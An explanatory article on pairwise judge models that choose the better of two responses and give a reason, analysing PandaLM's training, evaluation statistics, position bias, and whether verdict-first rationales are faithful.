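# Preference models that pick the better of two responses and explain the choice

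## What these models take in and give back

A preference model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two texts people would choose. Builders of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use preference models in place of human raters because training and testing require far more comparisons than they can afford to have people make. Most preference models return only a number. Others, called judge models, are themselves language models. A judge model reads a prompt and two responses, names the better response or declares a tie, and writes a reason. PandaLM, from 2023, is an early example. The judge model's choice is the verdict, and the text it gives as the reason is the rationale.

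Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Response 1 reads, "About 12 minutes, then cool it under the tap." Response 2 reads, "Four minutes is plenty. Eggs are also a great source of protein." The judge model receives the question and both responses in one prompt. It might return the verdict "response 1" with the rationale "Four minutes leaves the yolk liquid, and the remark about protein does not answer the question."

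The prompt also includes instructions on how to compare the responses. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a widely used set, written for a chat benchmark called MT-Bench. The model must weigh qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth, and must not favour a response for its length or its place in the prompt. It must then give a short explanation, followed by a letter for the winner or for a tie. A general-purpose chatbot model can act as a judge model with only this prompt, but developers have also trained models specially for the task.

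Evaluation software now defines pairwise judging by its two outputs. In flexeval, a library for testing language models published by the Japanese company SB Intuitions, a *PairwiseJudge* is a function that takes two items and returns "a tuple of the winner and the rationale", the winner being model 1, model 2 or a draw. The code takes the last number in the judge model's text as the verdict (1, 2, or 3 for a draw) and keeps the whole text as the rationale. If the last number is anything else, or there is no number, flexeval records a draw and logs a warning. So if a judge model named response 1 and then ended its rationale with "12 minutes is about right", flexeval would record a draw.

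Verdict and rationale come out of the same stream of text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At every step it computes a probability for each possible next token from everything before it, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has written so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of those steps:

P(t1, t2, …, tn | prompt) = P(t1 | prompt) × P(t2 | prompt, t1) × … × P(tn | prompt, t1, …, tn−1)

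Each part of the output can depend on earlier parts but not on later ones, so the words of the rationale can affect the verdict only if they come before it.

### The scalar reward model

The usual alternative is the scalar reward model, which gives each response a single number and no text. Developers typically build one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a score. To get from scores to preferences they use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. In its original form every item has a positive strength p, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability p1/(p1 + p2). Writing each strength as exp(s), where s is the score, gives

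P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s1 − s2)))

If the egg responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the probability that a person prefers response 1 is 1/1.22, or 82%. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82% because the formula uses only the difference, so a single score means nothing by itself. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out of training, its calibration, and its effects in use, rather than reading its raw score as an amount of quality.

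Training needs only pairs in which someone has marked the preferred response. The loss for each pair is −log P(preferred beats rejected), and training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. With the scores above, the loss is 0.20 if the human chose response 1 and 1.70 if the human chose response 2, so a surprising label changes the model much more than an expected one.

The numbers 2.0 and 0.5 contain no information about the runny yolk. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss of information formally. The researchers suppose that every comparison involves a list of qualities z (accuracy, politeness, length and so on) and weights w for how much each quality matters in that case. A scalar score approximates the weighted sum of the qualities, so a response that leads by 1.5 on accuracy and another that leads by 1.5 on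 charm end up with the same margin. The training label records which response won but not which quality decided it, so the model has to infer the weights from patterns across the whole dataset. If preferred responses often happen to be detailed, it learns to reward detail even where it is irrelevant. The researchers argue that on mathematics problems such a model tends to reward solutions that look complete, because checking the answer would take reasoning that the model does not do.

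*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some restrictions that come from the formula itself. The formula has no outcome for a tie, so if two responses have equal scores, it gives each a 50% chance of winning. If A outscores B and B outscores C, it must also favor A over C, although people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A response also keeps the same score whatever it is compared with, while a person may value a short answer differently beside a rambling one than beside another short one.

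A model that writes reasons will not necessarily choose better. On the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models across people with differing preferences, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters had the highest pairwise accuracy, 69.97%. A text-generating model about thirty times larger scored 69.77%, but its rankings were far less stable when the wording of the prompt changed. However, the larger model was ranking a whole list of responses at once, which is harder than picking the better of two. *RRC* (2026) made a closer comparison by training one scalar and one generative model from the same 3-billion-parameter base on the same preference data. The generative model ranked responses significantly better, but its advantage almost disappeared when it was used to assign scores during training. According to Lambert's textbook, generative reward models perform somewhat worse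 than existing ones on reward-model tests. Whether writing reasons improves the choice seems to depend on the model, the training and the task.

### Measuring a verdict

Label accuracy is the share of pairs on which the verdict matches a reference label, usually a human one. It is easy to compute and easy to overrate. A judge model that guesses between two responses will be right about half the time, and many researchers leave out the pairs that humans called a tie, which removes the awkward cases. Cohen's kappa corrects for the guessing:

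kappa = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the observed agreement and pe is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. If a judge model and a human agree on 80% of pairs and each picks response 1 half the time, pe is 0.5 and kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, computed accuracy and kappa for 21 judge models, including several that were at the frontier in April 2026. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared 2,391 pairs of chat responses, accuracy without ties ranged from 0.79 to 0.85, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can hardly explain all of it, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably account for much of the rest, since the accuracy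 figure excludes them and the kappa figure appears not to. Either way, a judge with "85% agreement with humans" on this benchmark is weaker than that figure suggests.

Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. It can affect a judge model, which takes both responses in one prompt, but not a scalar reward model that scores each response separately. Researchers test for it by giving the judge the same pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and checking whether it picks the same text. From the results they can compute the flip rate, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes. They can also compute position bias as Norman and colleagues measure it, which is the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to one position. In their tests, this distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, for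 which one position won about 69% of the time.

A judge model can have a low position bias and still have a high flip rate. Suppose it judges 100 pairs in both orders and its verdict changes on 20 of them. If it picked whichever response came first on all 20, the first position collects 120 of the 200 verdicts and the bias is 0.10. If it picked the first on ten of those pairs and the second on the other ten, the bias is zero, but the flip rate is still 20%.

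Accuracy can also hide whether a judge model changes its verdict when the two responses swap order. *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that when researchers average accuracy over both orders, a pair with conflicting verdicts counts as 50%. A model that is right in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs and changes its verdict on the other 40 therefore scores 80%, the same as a model that is right in both orders on 80 pairs and wrong in both on 20.

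The reference labels are noisy too. Inter-annotator agreement, given as a raw percentage or as kappa, measures how often people who label the same pair independently make the same choice. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labelled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.412. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. People also disagree with themselves. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same pairs again after three days, they chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

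A judge model can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other, so the 71.4% human agreement that the researchers with the 5,651 pairs call a practical upper bound is not a strict limit. Suppose each annotator independently picks the majority's answer 80% of the time. Two annotators then agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of pairs, but a judge model that always gave the majority's answer would match any one annotator 80% of the time. Something like this may have happened in *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides. Its automated judge matched 72.4% of the human choices that named a winner, while two annotators agreed on only 59.1% of the 154 pairs they shared, though the second percentage may count ties that the first leaves out.

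### What people do with the verdicts

The most familiar use of these models' verdicts is ranking other models. Testers give two chatbots the same prompts, have a judge model compare the responses, and count wins. The public benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard work this way. Developers also use verdicts to choose between training runs of a single model. Wang, Yu and colleagues built the judge model in *PandaLM* (2023) for this purpose, and used it to choose among 80 combinations of training settings for each of five models. In both uses, a person looks at the total, so errors that favor each side equally often partly cancel.

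The remaining use is to supply reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those that received higher rewards. A judge model whose verdicts serve as that reward is called a generative reward model. Its appeal is that it can judge responses such as a letter of condolence, which no program can check the way it can check a sum or run a piece of code. Errors matter more here than in a ranking, because training pushes the model towards anything the judge model wrongly favours.

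Comparisons are also awkward to turn into rewards. For eight responses to one prompt, a scalar reward model produces eight scores, but a model that compares every pair makes 28 judgements, or 56 if it judges each pair in both orders. One shortcut is to use the probability that the judge model assigns to the verdict token as a score. *RRC* did this in the comparison where the generative model's advantage almost disappeared. *Open Rubric System* (2026) still describes scalar reward models as the standard source of reward in training from human feedback.

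### Four separate questions

Label accuracy measures whether the verdict is right, and swapping the order of the responses tests whether it stays the same. Neither check requires anyone to read the rationale.

A judge model can pick the better response but give the wrong reason, and label accuracy still counts this as a full success. In an example from Wang, Wang and colleagues, a judge model compared two responses on the causes of the French Revolution. It picked the better one, but wrote that both were factually correct and that the winner had the clearer structure. The human reviewer had preferred the same response because the other contained historical errors.

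A rationale is faithful if it reports what in fact determined the verdict. A correct rationale can still be unfaithful. For example, "Four minutes leaves the yolk liquid" is true and a good reason to prefer response 1. But suppose that when the responses are swapped, the judge model picks the four-minute answer because it now comes first. Then the sentence about the yolk, though true, poorly describes how the model reached its original verdict.

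Whether a rationale helps depends on what the reader already knows. If it makes a claim about boiling an egg for four minutes, an experienced cook can check the claim and catch a wrong verdict. Someone who has never boiled an egg can judge only how fluent the rationale is, and may trust a wrong verdict more after reading it.

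## PandaLM: how it was built and how well it judges

PandaLM is a judge model built to help choose settings for instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a language model to follow written requests. These settings, called hyperparameters, include the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. In 2023 Stanford's Alpaca project tuned Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 instructions, and later projects mostly copied its settings. Finding better ones requires training many versions of a model and comparing what they write. Wang and colleagues wanted to automate the comparison without paying annotators or sending private data to an outside company, whose model might also change without notice, so they trained a judge that a laboratory could run on its own machines.

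### From instructions to training examples

The instructions came from the Alpaca dataset. To get responses, the researchers tuned five models of similar size with public weights: LLaMA-7B, Bloom-7B, Cerebras-GPT-6.7B, OPT-7B and Pythia-6.9B (the numbers are parameters in billions). They used the same instruction data and Alpaca's hyperparameters for all five. Each training pair consists of two models' responses to the same instruction.

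Five models can be paired in ten ways, so 52,000 instructions could produce 520,000 pairs, or just over a million examples if each pair appears in both orders. This is consistent with the figure of one million examples before filtering in the project's documentation, as copied by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms (2024).

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produced PandaLM's training labels in place of human annotators. For each pair of responses, it wrote a verdict, a short reason and its own answer to the instruction, called the reference answer. GPT-3.5 was prompted to consider correctness, conciseness, clarity, comprehensiveness, formality and adherence to the instruction, and to look for faulty logic, repetition, bad grammar and irrelevant material. PandaLM was trained to imitate these outputs, so it learned GPT-3.5's standards and any mistakes GPT-3.5 made consistently.

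Two filters then cut the million examples to 300,000. One used hand-written rules to remove invalid outputs. The other removed examples on which GPT-3.5 changed its verdict when the two responses switched places, because GPT-3.5 had a position bias even with a carefully written prompt. The two filters together removed about 70% of the examples, so that figure doesn't show how often GPT-3.5 changed its verdict.

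The swap filter catches only errors that depend on the order of the responses. If GPT-3.5 favours the longer response in either position, its verdict stays the same after the swap and PandaLM learns the same preference. Pairs of nearly equal quality are probably the most likely to flip, so the filter may also have left PandaLM with mostly clear-cut examples. The filter also compares only the verdicts. Suppose GPT-3.5 picked the 12-minute egg in both orders, but praised its accuracy the first time and its friendly tone the second. The example would pass because the verdicts agree, and no step in the pipeline checked whether the reasons were true.

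### What PandaLM learns to write

The training template opens by announcing two responses to a task and telling the model to evaluate them and write a reference answer. Labelled fields follow in a fixed order. This is how Wang and colleagues' own sample fills them:

| Field, in order | Content | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Find an example of the given kind of data | Alpaca dataset |
| Input | Qualitative data | Alpaca dataset |
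| Response 1 | An example of qualitative data is customer feedback. | one tuned model |
| Response 2 | An example of qualitative data is a customer review. | another tuned model |
| Verdict | Tie | GPT-3.5 |
| Rationale | Both responses are correct and provide similar examples of qualitative data. | GPT-3.5 |
| Reference answer | An example of qualitative data is an interview transcript. | GPT-3.5 |

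PandaLM starts as an ordinary LLaMA model and learns to continue the template one token at a time, as GPT-3.5 did. It writes the verdict as part of this text and has no separate component for it. The loss is the negative log probability the model gives to GPT-3.5's whole text, so training raises the probability of each token GPT-3.5 chose. In the example, the verdict is one word out of 21. If every token counts equally, training mostly teaches the model to reproduce the reason and the reference answer rather than to choose the winner.

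The researchers trained PandaLM for two epochs on eight Nvidia A100 processors, making about 4,700 updates with 128 examples each. They cut every example off at 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words for the instruction, both responses and the evaluation together, so PandaLM was not trained to compare long responses.

When PandaLM compares a new pair, it writes its verdict first, then its rationale, then a reference answer. The rationale therefore can't be based on the reference answer, although Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that PandaLM explains its choice "based on the reference response for the context". Learning to write reference answers may still have made PandaLM better at the task in general. The rationale also comes too late to affect the choice it explains.

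### The human test set

The researchers tested the model against human labels. They took instructions from the human-written evaluation set of Self-Instruct, an earlier project on generating training data with language models. These instructions are modelled on uses of nearly a hundred apps and websites, including Grammarly, Wikipedia and National Geographic. The same five tuned models wrote the responses. In one item from the documentation, the task is to sort a headline praising a Banksy exhibition into a news category. OPT-7B answered "Politics" and Pythia-6.9B answered "Arts & Culture", and all three annotators chose Pythia's answer.

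In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) count 252 different instructions in the test set. With ten pairings each, that makes 2,520 pairs, which agrees with the roughly 2,500 that Wang and colleagues began with. Three trained annotators from an outside company labelled each pair independently. The annotators' guidelines listed the same qualities as GPT-3.5's prompt, from conciseness to faulty logic, so the test measures agreement with people applying PandaLM's own criteria.

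The researchers then dropped the pairs on which the annotators differed widely. That left 999 pairs, with 105 ties, 422 wins for response 1 and 472 for response 2. Cohen's kappa was 0.85, 0.86 and 0.88 for the three pairings of annotators, much higher than the 0.412 among the experts who compared research reports. But Wang and colleagues removed disputed pairs specifically to keep agreement at about this level, so the kappas mostly reflect this filtering and don't show how far people agree about responses like these.

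The researchers say the discarded pairs needed extra knowledge or information that was hard to find. Some presumably just had responses of similar quality. The accuracy figures cover only the easier two-fifths of the original set. Filtering raises measured accuracy partly for a legitimate reason, since it removes many careless labels that can make a correct verdict look wrong. The rest of the increase comes from leaving out hard cases. If a judge model were right on 67% of the remaining pairs and would match a majority label on 50% of the discarded ones, its accuracy on the whole set would be about 57%.

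### Accuracy against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Wang and colleagues ran each judge in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its two verdicts conflicted, which left GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PandaLM-7B with about three times as many ties as the humans. The results were as follows, with the number of correct verdicts worked out from the accuracy:

| Judge | Accuracy | Correct verdicts of 999 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
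| GPT-3.5 | 63.0% | 629 | 0.582 |
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 664 | 0.618 |
| PandaLM-7B | 59.3% | 592 | 0.546 |
| PandaLM-70B, LoRA | 61.9% | 618 | 0.665 |
| PandaLM-70B | 66.9% | 668 | 0.692 |

The 70B models start from LLaMA 2, a later and larger release. LoRA is a training method that uses fewer computing resources because it adjusts only a small set of added weights.

None of these scores is high. Because response 2 won 472 times, a program that always answered "response 2" would score 47.2%. PandaLM-7B beat this baseline by 12 points, but a version trained without reasons or reference answers did not beat it. Untuned models scored below it. LLaMA-30B reached 42.2% after seeing five worked examples, and LLaMA-7B with no examples reached 12.1%, close to the 10.5% that a program would get by always answering "tie". So the training did teach the 7B model to compare responses in ways it could not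 before.

In the abstract of the paper's first version, Wang and colleagues credited PandaLM-7B with 93.75% of GPT-3.5's "evaluation ability", which is PandaLM-7B's F1 score (0.5456) divided by GPT-3.5's (0.5820). Ratios like this make a weak judge look better than it is, because even guessing gets a fairly high score. For example, the program that always answers "response 2" has 75% of GPT-3.5's accuracy.

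The later version adds the claim that PandaLM-70B surpasses GPT-4. In accuracy, the lead is four pairs out of 999. The standard error of either score is

√(0.667 × 0.333 / 999) ≈ 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points, nearly four times the 0.4-point lead. A fairer test uses the fact that both judges saw the same pairs, so that only the pairs on which one was right and the other wrong can separate them. Suppose there were 200 of those, with PandaLM-70B right on 102 and GPT-4 on 98. A fair coin tossed 200 times gives a split at least that uneven about 83% of the time. Even if the two judges differed on just four pairs and PandaLM-70B won them all, a coin would do the same, for one side or the other, one time in eight. No pattern of answers that fits these totals could make the lead statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Several pairs also share each instruction, so the test contains less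 independent evidence than 999 separate pairs would.

The F1 scores that give PandaLM-70B its larger lead over GPT-4, 0.692 to 0.618, are probably not comparable, because they seem to be averaged differently across the three outcomes. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a judge's verdicts for an outcome that are right, and recall, the share of pairs with that outcome that it labels correctly. If each outcome is weighted by its number of pairs, average recall must equal accuracy, since both are the total number of correct verdicts divided by 999. The two figures are identical for PandaLM-70B, but GPT-4 has an average recall of 0.682 and an accuracy of 0.665. GPT-4's average therefore seems to give the 105 ties as much weight as the 472 wins for response 2, and GPT-4 did badly on ties because it declared so many.

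The table shows that the 70B model was about as accurate as GPT-4 on these pairs and that the 7B model was less accurate. GPT-4 judged 72 more pairs correctly than PandaLM-7B, a gap of more than three standard errors, which is too large to put down to luck. PandaLM-70B beat its teacher, GPT-3.5, by 39 pairs, which is weaker evidence of a real difference. A student can outdo its teacher if the teacher's errors are partly random and the student learns only the regular pattern. Wang and colleagues largely credit the removal of noisy examples. However, they did not compare PandaLM with a version trained on the unfiltered data, and the 70B model judged 76 more pairs correctly than the 7B model, so the stronger starting model may explain much of the result.

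PandaLM-7B was more reliable at ranking models than at judging single pairs of responses. For each pairing of the five tuned models, the researchers counted how often each model won. PandaLM-7B named the same overall winner as the humans in nine of the ten pairings. The exception was Bloom against Pythia, where the humans were almost evenly split at 47 to 49. But PandaLM-7B's margins were often much smaller than the humans' margins. For example, the humans preferred LLaMA to Pythia by 58 to 27, while PandaLM-7B preferred it by 35 to 28.

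### Law, medicine and responses from other models

These tests all used responses from the same five models that produced the training data. Wang and colleagues also tried PandaLM on legal questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools, and on biomedical questions from PubMedQA and BioASQ. The responses came from openly available chatbots such as Vicuna and Alpaca. GPT-4 provided the labels because the researchers were short of time.

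| Questions | PandaLM-7B | PandaLM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 47.2% | 66.0% |
| PubMedQA | 61.5% | 76.9% |
| BioASQ | 51.5% | 77.3% |

These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, which had matched the human labels on only two-thirds of the general test pairs. A judge that repeated GPT-4's mistakes would therefore score higher than one that avoided them. The figures also don't measure whether the preferred response was legally or medically correct, although LSAT questions have correct answers that could be checked. A human check of 30 BioASQ samples established only that PandaLM-7B and GPT-4 both leaned towards Vicuna.

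Wang and colleagues compare these scores with the 33% expected from random guessing among three outcomes. If GPT-4 usually preferred Vicuna, always naming Vicuna would be a much harder baseline to beat. The number of pairs scored is also uncertain. The researchers say PubMedQA supplied 1,000 questions, but an accuracy over 1,000 pairs has at most three decimal places, and the reported values are 0.6154 and 0.7692. Those match 8/13 and 10/13, so the scored sample may have been far smaller.

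People labelled another small test, made up of responses from models that PandaLM had not seen in training. It had three sets of 100 pairs, each comparing a version of the original LLaMA with a LLaMA 2 model of about the same size. PandaLM and the human labellers both favoured LLaMA 2 in all three sets. PandaLM's recall was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.66, which is also its accuracy if the researchers weighted each outcome by how often the humans chose it. But always choosing LLaMA 2 would have been right on 70, 68 and 56 pairs. PandaLM therefore identified the better model overall but didn't show much skill at picking out the exceptions.

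The hardest outside test of PandaLM was Eval-P, which Li and colleagues built alongside their own judge model, Auto-J. Eval-P has 1,392 pairs of responses with human labels, 24 for each of 58 kinds of task, including summaries, code and emails. PandaLM agreed with the human labels on 38.9% of pairs, compared with 42.7% for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), 54.8% for Auto-J and 61.9% for GPT-4. PandaLM did worst on rewriting tasks, at 23.3%. Li and colleagues do not give the size of the PandaLM model they used, but it was presumably the 7B model, since that is the one the project's documentation offers for download.

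The fall from 59.3% to 38.9% exaggerates the difference because Li and colleagues scored more strictly. They counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the same response in both orders and the humans had chosen it too. PandaLM's verdicts were consistent on 66.8% of the pairs, so the other third counted as errors. On PandaLM's own test set, conflicting verdicts became a tie, which counted as correct if the humans had also called a tie. Ties also make up 27% of Eval-P, compared with 11% of PandaLM's test set.

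Counting only consistent verdicts removes some of this. PandaLM was right on 38.9/66.8, or 58%, of those, and GPT-4 on 61.9/85.9, or 72%. The 14-point gap is twice the 7-point gap on PandaLM's own test. The comparison is rough, since each judge was consistent on a different set of pairs, but it suggests that PandaLM did worse relative to GPT-4 on unfamiliar tasks and responses. Auto-J had a similar advantage here, because Li and colleagues drew most of its training and test pairs from the same public datasets.

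### Choosing training settings

PandaLM did well at choosing hyperparameters. For each of the five models, Wang and colleagues tried four learning rates, two optimizers (the rules for turning errors into weight changes) and two schedules for lowering the learning rate. They saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model, after each of five epochs. This gave 80 configurations per model (4 × 2 × 2 × 5), including Alpaca's default.

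PandaLM-7B chose among them in a knockout. The researchers split the 80 configurations into four blocks of 20, compared those in each block one after another to find the best, and then compared the four winners. A knockout among 80 takes 79 comparisons. Running each comparison in both orders for five models gives 790, close to the 800 the researchers report.

They then compared each chosen configuration with Alpaca's default on 170 instructions. The table gives wins, losses and ties for PandaLM's choice, along with the change in the model's average score on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

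| Model | Human raters | GPT-4 | Benchmark change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 82–21–67 | 40–17–113 | +1.5 |
| Bloom-7B | 79–23–68 | 44–34–92 | −0.3 |
| Cerebras-GPT-6.7B | 88–25–57 | 60–20–90 | −0.8 |
| OPT-7B | 68–26–76 | 39–30–101 | +0.05 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 82–31–57 | 52–30–88 | +1.0 |

On average, human raters preferred PandaLM's choice 79.8 times and Alpaca's default 25.2 times, with 65 ties. Even the narrowest human result, 68 to 26 for OPT, is very unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4 also favored PandaLM's choice for all five models, but the leads for Bloom and OPT are small enough to be due to chance.

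The benchmark scores hardly changed. Wang and colleagues mention a decline for Cerebras-GPT, but Bloom also declined slightly. Raters evidently preferred the new responses even though the models hadn't become more knowledgeable, which is plausible because the search was guided by clarity and completeness as well as correctness.

Selection and evaluation probably used the same instructions. Wang and colleagues call the 170 instructions taken from their human test set a "validation set", and they say PandaLM picked the best candidates on "the validation set", but they never state that the two are the same. If they are, the winning candidate may have done well partly by chance on those instructions.

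A rough calculation suggests that luck cannot explain the whole result. If all 80 configurations were equally good and each was compared with the default about 105 times, excluding ties, wins minus losses would have a standard deviation of √105, or about 10. The luckiest of the 80 would then finish about 25 ahead by chance. The average lead among human raters was 54.6, and chance would have raised their lead by less than 25 because PandaLM, not the raters, made the selection.

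PandaLM-7B's own verdicts also suggest that the configuration chosen for LLaMA did not mostly exploit PandaLM's quirks on these instructions. If it had, the improvement should have looked largest to PandaLM. But the win rates that Wang and colleagues report imply that PandaLM-7B preferred the chosen configuration to the default by only 33 to 27, with 110 ties, while human raters preferred it by 82 to 21. PandaLM-7B seems to recognize which model is better but greatly underestimate the difference, as it did when it ranked the five original models.

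A more serious limit is that the experiment compares PandaLM's chosen settings only with Alpaca's defaults, which any sensible search might have beaten. The default is three epochs of training, while the settings PandaLM chose for LLaMA, Bloom, OPT and Pythia use four or five, so training a little longer might have produced part of the gain without a judge. Wang and colleagues did not run the same search with GPT-3.5 as the judge or with a simple rule such as "take the last checkpoint". The human ratings show that PandaLM can guide a useful search, but not how much its verdicts contributed.

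The researchers also used PandaLM-7B, without human raters, to test whether LoRA works as well as training all of a model's weights. Full training won for all five models, by 66 to 35 for Bloom and 71 to 21 for Pythia. Margins as wide as Pythia's can probably be trusted, given how PandaLM-7B performed at ranking models.

### What the rationales look like

PandaLM's rationales are short. The one in the training example is a single 11-word sentence that is true but adds little to the verdict of a tie. With a different noun at the end, it would fit many other ties. Li and colleagues criticized PandaLM and similar models for giving brief explanations or none, which they thought made the results less reliable.

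Wang and colleagues present the rationale as one of PandaLM's strengths and say the model identifies logical fallacies, repetition and irrelevant material, but they did not test this. Their test set has three human labels for each pair but no human reasons to compare the rationales with. Apart from training a version without reasons, they analysed the rationales only by counting the 16 most common words in a sample of 80,000 outputs from PandaLM-7B. This can show which qualities come up in the rationales, but not whether a response described as clearer is in fact clearer.

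Auto-J writes longer rationales, which give a reader more to check. Li and colleagues give an example in which it compares two emails telling a family about flights booked for Thanksgiving. It considers purpose, tone, content, personal touch and amount of information, then chooses response 2, as the human annotator did. But one of its reasons is weak. It credits response 2 with more detail about the trip, "such as the arrival and departure dates", when response 1 also gives both dates and response 2 adds only the days of the week.

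## Writing the reason before or after the verdict

Auto-J compares the two responses in writing and then names a winner, whereas PandaLM names the winner first. The rationale can influence the verdict only if the model writes it before the verdict. When the verdict comes first, someone who only wants the winner can stop the model before it generates the explanation.

### How the two orders differ

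Let q stand for the prompt and the pair of responses, v for the verdict and r for the rationale. A verdict-first judge model produces a given output with probability

p(v, r | q) = p(v | q) × p(r | q, v)

When the model writes its verdict first, the verdict depends only on the input q. The rationale depends on both q and the verdict, so the model will probably defend whichever response it picked. Stopping the model after it names a winner doesn't change the choice.

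A rationale-first judge model produces the same two parts with probability p(r | q) × p(v | q, r). Its overall chance of reaching a particular verdict is a sum over every rationale it might have written:

p(v | q) = Σr p(r | q) × p(v | q, r)

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of writing about the runny yolk, and then picks response 1 in 95% of cases. Otherwise it praises the extra fact about protein, and then picks response 1 in only 20% of cases. Its overall chance of picking response 1 is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 72.5%. If better instructions made it write about the yolk 90% of the time, that chance would rise to 87.5%. The model writes only one rationale per run, so the verdict depends on which one it happens to write.

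The order makes no difference in probability theory, because any joint distribution over the verdict v and the rationale r can be factored in either order. A student model that copied its teacher's distribution perfectly would reach each verdict with the same probability in either order. Real models don't copy it perfectly, partly because a language model does a limited amount of computation before each token. A verdict-first judge has to finish the comparison before it writes anything, while a rationale-first judge can write down the answer to a sum and use it when choosing. This suggests that writing the rationale first should help most when a comparison takes several steps, and little when the better response is obvious.

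A rationale written before the verdict can affect it, but may not. If p(v | q, r) is nearly the same for every rationale r, the model would have chosen the same winner whatever it wrote. When the verdict comes first, the explanation can't affect it, but the request for an explanation still can, because that request is part of the prompt q.

### PandaLM trained without reasons

PandaLM gives its verdict before its reason, and it judges just as accurately without writing the reason. PandaLM-7B's accuracy was 59.26% both when it wrote out a full evaluation and when Wang and colleagues took its verdict from the probabilities it gave the three possible outcomes.

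The rationales could still help during training. With a for the reference answer, the loss on one example is

−log p(v | q) − log p(r | q, v) − log p(a | q, v, r)

and all three terms adjust the same weights. A model that learns to write "Response 2 repeats itself" may get better at detecting repetition, which could then improve its verdicts.

To test this, Wang and colleagues trained a version of PandaLM-7B on the verdicts alone. Its accuracy was 47.25%, 12 points below the full model. They concluded that the reasons and reference answers "significantly aid LLMs in understanding the evaluation tasks". In an appendix they credit the explanation, but they removed both at once, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. To separate the effects, they would have needed two more versions, one trained on verdicts with reasons and one on verdicts with reference answers.

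The scores also suggest that the label-only model hardly compared the responses. Its accuracy of 47.25% (472 of 999) is exactly what a program that always answers "response 2" would get. That program would have a precision of 0.223 and an F1 of 0.303, averaged over the three outcomes in proportion to how often humans chose them. The label-only model's F1 was close, at 0.3152, but its precision was higher, at 0.4505.

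A few other verdicts are enough to explain the higher precision. Suppose the model answered "response 2" on 985 pairs and was right on 465, answered "response 1" on 13 and was right on 7, and wrongly declared one tie. Then

accuracy = (465 + 7) / 999 = 0.4725

precision = (472 × 465/985 + 422 × 7/13 + 105 × 0) / 999 = 0.4505

F1 = (472 × 0.638 + 422 × 0.032 + 105 × 0) / 999 = 0.315

Precision rises so much because the 13 "response 1" verdicts determine the precision for that outcome, which carries 42% of the weight. The published recall, 0.4725, equals the accuracy, as it should with this weighting. Wang and colleagues do not publish the model's individual verdicts, so these counts are a reconstruction, and others may fit. But a model that used all three outcomes sensibly would be very unlikely to have an F1 so far below its accuracy. The full PandaLM-7B has an F1 of 0.546 and an accuracy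 of 0.593.

The 12-point gap therefore seems to be between a working judge and a failed training run. It doesn't show how much reasons would add to a judge that had already learned from labels to compare responses. The extra text may have made training work, since a one-word target gives the model little to learn from. Or the training settings may have been wrong for such short targets. Wang and colleagues report one result for each version, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

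They probably also scored the two versions differently. Their usual rule counts a pair as a tie if the verdicts from its two orders conflict, so a model that always answered "response 2" would tie on every pair and score only 10.5%. The label-only model's 47.25% therefore probably comes from judging each pair in only one order.

Wang and colleagues describe the label-only version as "akin to a traditional reward model", but a scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it can't fail by always choosing the response shown second.

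### JudgeLM and Auto-J

*JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) also gives its verdict before its reason, and its developers did test the order. They trained models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on up to 100,000 judgements written by GPT-4. JudgeLM first scores each response, for example 10 and 1. The higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. The explanation comes after the scores, and a user can leave it out.

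Leaving out the explanation saves a lot of time. On one processor, the 7B model took 6 hours 40 minutes to judge 5,000 pairs with explanations and 24 minutes without. Zhu and colleagues present this as an advantage over PandaLM, which also took 6 hours 40 minutes. But PandaLM also writes its verdict first, so a user could save about as much time by stopping it early.

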